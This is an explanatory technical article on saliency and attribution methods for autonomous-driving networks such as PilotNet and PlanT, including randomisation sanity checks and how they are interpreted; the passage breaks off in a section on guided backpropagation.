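# Sanity checks and ground-truth tests of saliency methods on driving networks

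## What does a saliency map of a driving network claim to show?

A saliency map assigns a score to each pixel, region or object in a single input to a neural network. Each score is meant to show how much that part of the input contributed to one of the network's outputs. For a driving network, the input is usually a camera image, and engineers draw the scores over it as a heat map, bright where the network supposedly relied on the image and dark elsewhere. An attribution method computes the scores. Many such methods exist, and two of them can produce quite different maps from the same image and network.

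The demand for saliency maps comes from the way engineers now build driving systems. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) contrasts modular systems with end-to-end networks. A modular system has separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control, so an engineer can usually trace an error to the component that made it. An end-to-end network is a single learned model that maps sensor input directly to steering, speed or a planned path. It has no intermediate stages to inspect, and a saliency map is one way to get some account of its decisions afterwards.

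### Two networks that drive

PilotNet, built at Nvidia, turns one camera image into one steering command. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, trained it on frames from a front-facing camera, each paired with the human driver's steering at that moment. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so the command is zero on a straight road and grows as the curve tightens. The image passes through a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers (activations) that are high wherever some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The fully connected layers combine the last feature maps into the single value 1/r.

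*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), built for the driving simulator CARLA, takes a list of objects as input, whereas PilotNet takes an image. Each nearby vehicle and each upcoming segment of the route is represented as a box with a position, an orientation and a size, plus a speed for vehicles. A transformer, a type of network in which every item of the input can pass information to every other, turns the list into four waypoints, the positions the car should reach at successive moments. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds pedestrians, static obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights to the list, and separates speed from steering in the output. According to *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), this version outputs eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart, of which the third and fourth set the speed, and twenty path points a metre apart,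 which set the steering.

PlanT is only the planning half of a driving system, since the simulator supplies the objects. Renz and colleagues also ran it with a perception module that extracts the objects from camera and lidar data. The object list is convenient for testing explanations because deleting a car from it is far easier than altering a camera image or lidar scan in a controlled way.

### One output at a time

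Most attribution methods start from a function f that returns a single number, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out. That number is the explained output. PilotNet outputs only one number, so there is no choice to make. PlanT 2.0 outputs 28 points with two coordinates each, so the explained output could be any of these 56 numbers or any quantity computed from them.

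What a correct saliency map marks depends on which output it explains. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe how PlanT responds to a slow car ahead. On a road with one lane in each direction, PlanT cuts its planned speed and leaves its planned path almost unchanged. On a road with several lanes, it may instead plan a lane change at nearly constant speed. A correct map of the planned speed would therefore mark the car in the first scene and hardly mark it in the second, while a correct map of the steering would do the reverse.

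PlanT 2.0's eighth waypoint is the car's planned position after two seconds. A car that holds 10 m/s travels 20 metres in that time, and one that brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² travels 16 metres, so the forward coordinate reflects braking. The sideways coordinate reflects steering. The planned speed comes from waypoints about one second ahead. If a pedestrian causes the plan to slow down only after that, a correct map of the two-second position marks the pedestrian, but a correct map of the planned speed does not. The caption "what the network used" would therefore be inaccurate for either map, even though both maps are correct.

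Some researchers explain the whole trajectory at once, which requires reducing it to one number. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners with six cameras and uses the distance between the original trajectory and the one the planner produces from altered images. This distance doesn't show the direction of the change, so a region whose removal makes the car brake can score the same as one whose removal makes it accelerate. The distance is also at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so a method that uses only slopes around the original image gets nothing useful from it. *TuringPAI* (2026) shows maps for "the planned trajectory" over seven camera views, using integrated gradients (defined below). Integrated gradients also needs a single number, and using the sum of the trajectory's coordinates would give a different map from using the position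 of its last point.

Other planners score several candidate trajectories and pick one. For these planners, a saliency map is meant to explain the score of one candidate, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) notes that attributions can differ considerably between candidates in the same scene.

### How the methods compute their scores

In what follows x is the input, with values x₁ to x_d (pixels, or objects in PlanT's case), and f(x) is the explained output.

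The gradient is the simplest method:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for pixel i measures how fast the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and everything else stays fixed. Many users drop its sign. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the gradient for every pixel.

A gradient gives the slope only at the current input, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the switch-like function inside most image networks. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower f to 0. For the same reason, a pedestrian might get a score near zero when they are so close that the network already brakes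 as hard as it can.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\phi_i(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big|\,\partial_i f(x+\epsilon_k)\Big|$$

Here ∂ᵢf is the gradient for pixel i, and ε₁ to ε_n are separate draws of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The resulting map looks less speckled than a raw gradient map, and it depends on σ. In the example above, noise with σ = 1 moves the input onto the sloping part 16% of the time, so the score rises from 0 to 0.16.

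Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at one point by the slopes along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input x′, usually a black image, to the actual input:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the example now gets a score of 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, which is multiplied by the factor of 2 in front. In general the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

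The baseline represents the absence of everything, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero. A black image suits an image classifier because it contains no dog, for example. It suits steering less well, because a steering network may not output zero on a black image, and zero is itself a decision to drive straight on. A black baseline also gives every truly black pixel a score of zero, whatever its role, because x_i − x′_i is zero. Tyres and the shadows under cars are the most obvious examples.

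Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that was off during the forward pass. The guided version also blocks it wherever the signal coming back is negative, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. If a is the value entering a ReLU and R the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal passed down is

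$$R_{\text{below}}=\mathbf{1}[a>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\cdot R$$

The guided rule produces sharper pictures, though they are no longer gradients of f. Reversing the sign of f only reverses the sign of a gradient map, but under the guided rule it changes which signals pass through. A guided map of a steering network can therefore depend on whether the engineers wrote left turns as positive or negative numbers.

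*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer. Call its feature maps A¹, A² and so on, each with Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of f over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the maps with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is still coarse, because with PilotNet's filter sizes, neighbouring cells of the last layer lie eight pixels apart in the input and each cell depends on a patch 61 pixels wide. Keeping only the positive part makes sense for finding the regions that raise the score for "dog". For the steering output 1/r, however, it discards every region that pushes the steering to one of the two sides, unless one computes a second map for −f.

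Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch p with some reference value, grey for instance, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$\phi_p(x)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }p\text{ replaced})$$

For an object-based planner, the patch is an object, and covering it means deleting it from the input. Yang and colleagues combine removal with the reverse test, in which they blank out everything except the chosen regions and check how close the trajectory stays to the original.

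Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present and the others take reference values. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all d features. In words: add the features one by one in random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. Suppose a network brakes, with output 1, only if two cues are both present, and otherwise outputs 0. Occlusion gives each cue a score of 1, because removing either one cancels the braking. The Shapley value gives each one half, and the scores again add up to the total. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations, which is hopeless beyond about 20 features, so users sample the orders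 or group pixels into regions.

Attention weights are available only in transformers. In each layer, several parallel units called attention heads update every item as a weighted mixture of the items, and the weights are there to read off at no extra cost. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three ways of boiling these weights down to one score per object:

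- Last averages the heads of the final layer only.
- Sum adds the weights of all heads in all layers. Renz and colleagues used this score for the original PlanT.
- Rollout multiplies the layers' averaged attention matrices together, after adding the identity matrix to each to account for the connections that carry an item past the layer unchanged.

The weights measure how much of an object's information flows into an output item, not how much the output's value would change without the object. The total score also makes it unclear which output is being explained, because it adds up the weights for two speed waypoints and twenty path points, which gives ten steering terms for every speed term.

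VisualBackProp is the one method in this list that its inventors made for steering networks. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, wanted a debugging tool fast enough to run in the car, cheaper than the network's own forward pass. It works as follows:

1. Average all feature maps of each convolutional layer into one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the one before it.
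3. Multiply the two, point by point.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply it with the next averaged map, and so on down to the input image.
5. Rescale the final mask to values between 0 and 1.

The deep maps supposedly hold only relevant information and the shallow ones supply the resolution. Under simplifying assumptions about the network, the inventors show that the score of a pixel X with value γ(X) is

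$$\phi(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

where P runs over all paths through the network from X to the last convolutional layer, a_e is the activation at the end of each step e, and c is a constant. Their own measure of a pixel's contribution to that layer has a_e·w_e/(a_e + b_e) in place of a_e, with w_e the connection weight and b_e the bias, a constant inside each unit.

Neither formula contains f. The calculation stops at the last convolutional layer and leaves out PilotNet's three fully connected layers, which its designers intended as the steering controller. If one set of fully connected layers for steering and another for speed share the same convolutional layers, VisualBackProp returns the same map for both. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises this objection and doubts that the method finds the region that contributes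 to the output. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) interprets the mask more cautiously, as showing which areas activate the last convolutional layer. Activation alone doesn't prove that the decision uses a pattern. In the PilotNet paper, Bojarski and colleagues do conclude that the masks show what determines the steering, and they support this with a separate experiment in which they shift the highlighted pixels.

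### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how closely a saliency map matches what the network's output depends on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects the network to look at. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which calls faithfulness "correctness", collects warnings from many researchers against confusing the two. Of the 312 papers it reviews that introduce an explanation method, one in three supports its method only with examples that look reasonable.

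Suppose a steering network was trained on city streets where the painted lane line always runs parallel to the kerb. Either feature would be enough to work out the steering angle, and the network happened to learn to use the kerb. An attribution method then produces a map that highlights the lane lines but not the kerb. This reassures the engineer, since a human driver would use the lane lines. The map is plausible but unfaithful. The error becomes apparent on the first street where the kerb curves into a bus bay and the lane line continues straight, because the car follows the kerb.

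The engineer probably could not have noticed this from the map. The steering angle doesn't help either, because it is the same whichever cue the network uses. A faithful method would highlight the lane lines if the network steered by them, but a method that highlights any sharp edge would do so whatever the network used, because fresh paint on asphalt is about as sharp an edge as a road offers. An odd-looking map is just as hard to interpret, since either the network has learned something odd or the method is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem when they tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment. They could not tell whether a fault lay in the network, in the method or in side effects of altering the image, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

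Driving networks can rely on cues that people don't expect. When Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a roadworks scene, they found that PlanT 2.0 reacts to the traffic cones behind the warning sign and ignores the sign. Without the cones, it does not react to the obstacle. A faithful saliency map of that decision would not highlight the warning sign, and a reviewer might well reject the map as broken.

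Quantifying the judgement helps only if the number measures something about the network. Renz and colleagues showed a rule-based expert driver only the vehicle with PlanT's highest attention score, and the expert kept about 97% of its normal driving score. When it saw only the nearest vehicle, it kept 29%. So attention picks out vehicles that matter for safe driving by the expert's rules. This is a careful measurement of plausibility, in the sense used here. Whether PlanT's own plan depends on those vehicles is a separate question, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, and the experiment does not measure it.

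To test whether a map is faithful, researchers must compare it with something other than a person's expectations. Randomisation tests compare a trained network's maps with those of the same network after its weights are replaced by random numbers, or with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. In planted-cue tests, researchers add a feature to the training scenes and make the network rely on it, so they know what the map should highlight. In intervention tests, they change one part of the scene, for example by removing a car, and compare the map's scores with the measured change in the plan. Other tests compare maps with each other, either from different attribution methods applied to the same decision or from retrained networks that share a design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the data.

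## Does the map change when weights or labels are randomised?

A network with random weights has learned nothing about driving, so if an attribution method draws much the same map for it as for the trained network, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one that randomises a network's weights and one that randomises its training labels. They applied the tests to image classifiers and a medical network, years before anyone tried either on a driving network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Playing the network backward* (2026) use the 2018 weight test to check new saliency maps.

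### The two procedures

The model-randomisation test has a cascading version and an independent version. The cascading version goes like this:

1. Compute the trained network's map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one that produces the output, with random numbers. Compute the map again for the same image and the same output.
3. Leave that layer random, randomise the layer below it as well, and compute the map again.
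4. Carry on down to the first layer, and compare every map with the original.

At the end of the cascade, only the network's architecture is left. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises a single layer, computes the map, and restores the trained weights before moving on to the next layer. This isolates the map's dependence on each layer, whereas every step of the cascade after the first starts from a network that already has randomised layers.

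Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. Their main network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs from ImageNet. It has so many layers that they randomised it block by block, in 17 steps.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the data-randomisation test on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They shuffled the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a sandal might be labelled "coat", and trained a new network of the same design. Because the images no longer predicted the labels, the network could only memorise them. They trained it until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, but on new images it did no better than guessing. They then computed maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, using the same test images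 for both.

The 95% matters because a network that had not fitted the shuffled labels would be barely trained, and comparing its maps with the original's would amount to a second weight-randomisation test.

### When are two maps alike?

A method passes if its maps differ substantially between the two networks, which calls for some way of measuring similarity. Adebayo and colleagues use four measures. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only their order. Rank the n pixels of each map from highest score to lowest, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. If there are no ties,

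$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated orders. One version ranks the scores with their signs, and the other ranks their absolute values.

Take a steering network and an image divided into four regions, where a positive score means that the region pushes the steering to the left. The numbers below are invented:

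| Region | Trained: score | Rank with sign | Rank by size | Randomised: score | Rank with sign | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line | +0.8 | 1 | 1 | +0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Car ahead | +0.4 | 2 | 3 | −0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sky | −0.1 | 3 | 4 | +0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Kerb | −0.6 | 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking the regions by absolute value gives the same order before and after randomisation, so every rank difference d is 0 and ρ = 1. Ranking them by signed value moves the car from second to fourth and the kerb from fourth to second. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. A heat map without signs would look almost the same before and after, although the randomised network now responds to the car and the kerb in the opposite direction. In a steering network the sign distinguishes left from right, so the signed correlation deserves more weight there than it would for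 a classifier.

The third measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It slides a small window over both maps, here five pixels wide, and compares the two patches p and q inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q)=\frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q+c_1)(2\sigma_{pq}+c_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2)}$$

μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ_pq is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms in the denominator are near zero. The SSIM score is the average over all windows. The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the strength of edges in each direction within each cell, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' records. SSIM and HOG both respond to outlines, so their scores stay high when two maps show the outlines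 of the same objects.

Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images to see how unrelated maps score on the four measures. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero. However, the researchers set no cut-off for failing, and they judged the methods by the curves and the pictures together.

### What happened to the classifiers' maps

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, no matter how many layers were randomised. In the label test, the guided maps changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant for a network that had only memorised random labels.

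The example closest to steering is a network that estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray, since it also outputs a single number. Adebayo and colleagues randomised all of its weights, and on the X-ray they show, the guided backpropagation map remained practically indistinguishable from the trained network's. They cite Nie and colleagues' theoretical argument that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why the weights make so little difference.

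Integrated gradients and the simpler gradient-times-input method gave the kind of mixed result shown in the table above. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3 were randomised. The unsigned correlation stayed high, as did SSIM and HOG similarity, and the bird in the test photograph was still recognisable in the maps after many randomisation steps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same persistence for gradient times input.

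When a method multiplies gradients by the input image, black pixels always score zero, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of any network. The same is true of integrated gradients with a black baseline. Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of the multiplication by replacing the gradients with random vectors, and the image still dominated the result. On a night-time road, where most of the image is close to black, such a map would favour headlights, street lamps and lit road signs even if the weights were random.

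SmoothGrad's map changed a good deal in both tests, but it does not become pure noise as the weights are randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes what remains as a noisy edge detector. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, along with those of the two guided methods, perhaps because a coarse, smooth map has little fine detail to change.

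An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so randomising weights or labels would not change its output, and it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like the edge detector's and responded least to randomisation. This is a particular problem for driving, because an edge detector run on a road scene would give a very plausible map.

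A small calculation shows how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. Take a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, which it applies at every position of the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel s is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}=\sum_{u} w_u\,a_{s+u}$$

where u runs over the nine offsets that the filter covers, and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an evenly coloured area all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value. This is true for nearly any w, random ones included. In this tiny network even the plain gradient, which passed on Inception v3, draws edges. A pass on a deep classifier therefore doesn't guarantee one on a shallower network such as PilotNet, with its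 five convolutional layers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results can also depend on the images. Sarpong and Commey treat passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

### Object detectors

Object detectors are more relevant to driving, because a car's perception module has to find vehicles and pedestrians. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "person", and four coordinates for its edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) computed separate maps for the class and for the coordinates, because a detector may use different parts of the image to classify an object and to locate its edges.

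They tested Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0, three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of both to each detector, for twelve combinations in total. They randomised the weights from the last layers down and produced maps at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% randomisation for 15 images drawn at random from a COCO test set.

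Besides SSIM, Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps by eye on six points. A method gains a point for each of the following and loses one if the opposite holds:

- the randomised network's map does not look like the output of an edge detector;
- it does not highlight only the object in question;
- it highlights more than one object;
- its texture differs from that of the trained network's map;
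- it is free of artefacts such as grids or parallel lines;
- its range of values has changed.

One more point goes to any method that does well on at least one of the six, so the best possible score is 7 and each bad mark costs two points. The plain and SmoothGrad versions of a method always scored the same:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
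| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | nowhere |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | maps resemble an edge detector's output |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | artefacts with both methods; with guided backpropagation also unchanged texture and no spread to other objects |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that explainability depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scores fit that conclusion, but part of the difference arises simply because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, and guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs. As they note, guided backpropagation therefore acts like the ordinary gradient on this detector, and the gradient had already passed when tested on classifiers. The score of 7 for this combination is therefore little evidence about guided backpropagation itself.

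As Faster R-CNN's weights were randomised, a checkerboard artefact appeared in its saliency maps. With guided backpropagation, SSIM between the fully randomised network's map and the original was comparatively high. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to the checkerboard, whose pattern stayed similar even as its centre of mass moved across the image, because SSIM compares patterns within small windows. Such grids usually arise from the way a network's filters overlap when they move in steps of several pixels. This overlap depends on the architecture, so randomising the weights doesn't change it. The high SSIM therefore reflects a shared pattern and doesn't show whether the two maps highlight the same part of the photograph.

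Padmanabhan and colleagues contradict themselves on the model-randomisation test. They write in the text that all the attribution methods pass, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed, but they write in the figure captions that Faster R-CNN fails. Their scoring rule probably explains part of the conflict, since a method passes if it earns a point on any one of six criteria. Faster R-CNN with guided backpropagation does badly on three and still passes. A change in the range of values would be enough to pass even if the saliency map looked the same, so the scores and maps are a better guide here than the verdict.

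For the data-randomisation test, Padmanabhan and colleagues switched to sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons, because training a detector on COCO takes too long. They trained one SSD detector on the true labels and another on random classes, with random noise added to the box coordinates. They trained the second until its mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, reached 80% on the training images. They report that all four methods gave different maps for the two networks, so none failed the test.

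The maps made with smoothed integrated gradients differed substantially for one object, a chain. For the other objects in that comparison, only the texture and strength changed. The maximum scores differed by a factor of more than ten trillion, but this difference in strength does not show that the maps highlight different places. Rescaling both maps to the same range, as people usually do before looking at them, removes it.

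Padmanabhan and colleagues' data show that the same attribution method can respond to the weights in one detector and barely respond in another, which is a good reason to repeat the weight test on the network one wants to explain. Their data don't support their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight test and the label test, because they ran the label test only on SSD.

Randomising a detector's weights can also change which detections the maps explain. *ODAM* (2023), which proposes its own maps for detectors, compares maps from a trained and an untrained network by eye and counts the difference as a pass. But the untrained network's detections were completely wrong, so the two maps explain different detections and might differ for that reason alone. A steering network always outputs one steering value, even with random weights, so its maps explain that same output throughout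 the cascade.

### Networks that choose actions

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested Atari-playing networks, which resemble driving networks in that they choose an action from an image. They covered occlusion and four related methods that the classifier experiments mostly left out, all of which alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. They ran the cascade on 1,000 game states for each of four games. Because a random network may reverse the sign of a map, they compared each map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher similarity.

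Two of the five methods stood out for responding poorly to changes in the weights. LIME, which scores whole segments of the image, kept a very high HOG similarity, probably because a separate algorithm segments the image before the network is run, so the outlines don't change with the weights. Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles of the image, depended only weakly on the output layer compared with occlusion. A method can therefore rerun the network for every score and still respond poorly to its weights.

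### Results on driving networks

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) applied the model-randomisation test to a steering network in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They wanted to know whether a network relies on the same parts of a real scene and of its simulated copy, and they used the cascade to check the maps on which that comparison depends. Their attribution method searches for a small change to the image that shifts the steering output by about 0.1. The search takes 80 steps, and each step accounts for how far the output still is from its target, how much the image has changed, and how rough the altered image is. The map shows how much each pixel had to change.

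Safaei and colleagues randomised the steering network layer by layer, starting from the output. The saliency map's rank correlation with the original fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 once every layer was random. They conclude that the map depends substantially on the trained weights, and they attribute the remaining similarity to the image's geometry, which is known to influence gradient-based explanations.

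That reading is fair, but a similarity of 0.56 is high for a network that has learned nothing. Unrelated maps score about zero, as the comparison with noise showed. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the search on the intact steering network from slightly different starting points, on six frames, the maps correlated at 0.82 on average. The score can therefore fall from 1.00 to roughly 0.82 without any change to the weights, so the drop to 0.56 is less impressive than it looks.

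Part of the similarity may come from the search itself. The roughness penalty pushes the search to smooth the image at edges, where neighbouring pixels differ, and it does so for trained and random networks alike because it doesn't involve the network. Safaei and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the weights, and they don't give the number of frames behind the 0.56.

They also tried the cascade on YOLOP, a perception network with one output for the drivable area and another for the lane lines. The randomised maps became almost constant. A constant map has no order to compare, so the rank correlation is undefined. The maps clearly depend on the weights in the sense that their pattern disappears when the weights are randomised, but the test can't be used to determine how the highlighted regions would shift in a network that still responds to the image.

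The closest thing to a test on a bird's-eye-view model, which combines the views of several cameras into one map around the car, is a check on SpatialDETR. This detector predicts three-dimensional boxes from six camera images. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, scored each image region by its largest attention weight across all heads and layers. When they randomised all the model's weights, the maps became meaningless, which they counted as a pass. They judged the maps by eye and used none of the four similarity measures.

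In their second experiment, Beemelmanns and colleagues kept the trained backbone, the convolutional part that extracts features from the camera images, and randomised only the transformer that turns those features into boxes. The maps became very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. They take the noise as evidence that the maps depend on the transformer. The remaining highlights are evidence that a map can also mark a car because the backbone responds strongly to cars, even when the transformer has learned nothing.

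Nobody appears to have published results of either test for a network that plans a path, or of label randomisation for any driving network. For example, nobody seems to have tested PlanT's attention scores this way.

Cascading randomisation of PilotNet starts with the three fully connected layers. VisualBackProp never uses these layers, so by definition its map is identical after the first three steps, with a rank correlation of exactly 1, even though the steering output is random. The map can change only once the randomisation reaches the convolutional layers.

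Recent work on planners checks saliency maps by means other than randomisation. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026), which covers the planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, repeats its analysis with a second attribution method and measures the effect of masking or restoring the marked regions. *TuringPAI* compares integrated-gradients maps from two versions of a driving network by eye and finds that both mark broadly similar objects in similar places. Such maps can keep the outlines of a scene even when the weights are random, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two versions plan from the same cues. Randomising the weights of both networks and comparing their maps again would show how much of the resemblance comes from the input images.

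The label test would take more work. For PilotNet, an engineer would shuffle the steering commands among the video frames and train a new network until it fitted them about as closely as the original fits the true ones. Consecutive frames look almost identical but would now have unrelated commands, which makes them much harder to memorise than shuffled digits. A network that can't distinguish the frames will learn to output the average command for all of them. Its output would then barely depend on the image, which alone would change a gradient map. The engineer would therefore have to confirm that the network had memorised the commands before counting the change as a pass.

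## What does passing or failing a randomisation test show?

A saliency map that doesn't depend on a network's weights can't explain them, but a map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong parts of the image.

A useless method that passes is easy to build. It could add up all the weights of a steering network, seed a random-number generator with the sum, and fill the map with the output, ignoring the camera image. Any change to the weights gives a new seed and an unrelated map, so the rank correlation with the original drops to about zero at the first step of the cascade. Changing a single weight by a millionth would expose the method, because the steering would stay practically the same while the map changed completely, but the randomisation tests don't include this check.

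### When the task causes the failure

A faithful attribution method can also fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network marks that digit. The correct map for a random network may mark it too, because the random filters also respond to the only strokes in the image. The two maps then look alike, which counts as a failure. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since most show one centred object.

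In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter tests it on. The remedy is to consider several tasks t that could have produced the same image x:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

S(x; M_t) is the map for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that image x came from task t. The 2018 tests used only the natural task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which a correct map would have to differ from a random network's.

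In the simplest experiment, they deleted the bottom half of roughly every second digit and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and the random one.

They then trained networks on the same images with different targets. Each image showed a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, if any, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the digit network and the shape for the shape network. In a version with photographs, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation then marked only the relevant picture, whereas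 it marked both for the pretrained network before fine-tuning and for a random ResNet18.

So both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, done carefully, is too weak to tell the methods apart. Their evidence is limited, since they judged example maps by eye and tried only these two methods, but it is enough to cast doubt on a general verdict against guided backpropagation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failure counts against a particular combination of method, network and task. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text. There is no strong reason to expect them to carry over to driving networks.

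### What guided backpropagation ignores

Part of the original result came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided maps identical even when the cascade reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps change when the cascade reaches those layers, but they still stay the same when only the last layer, which produces the prediction, is random.

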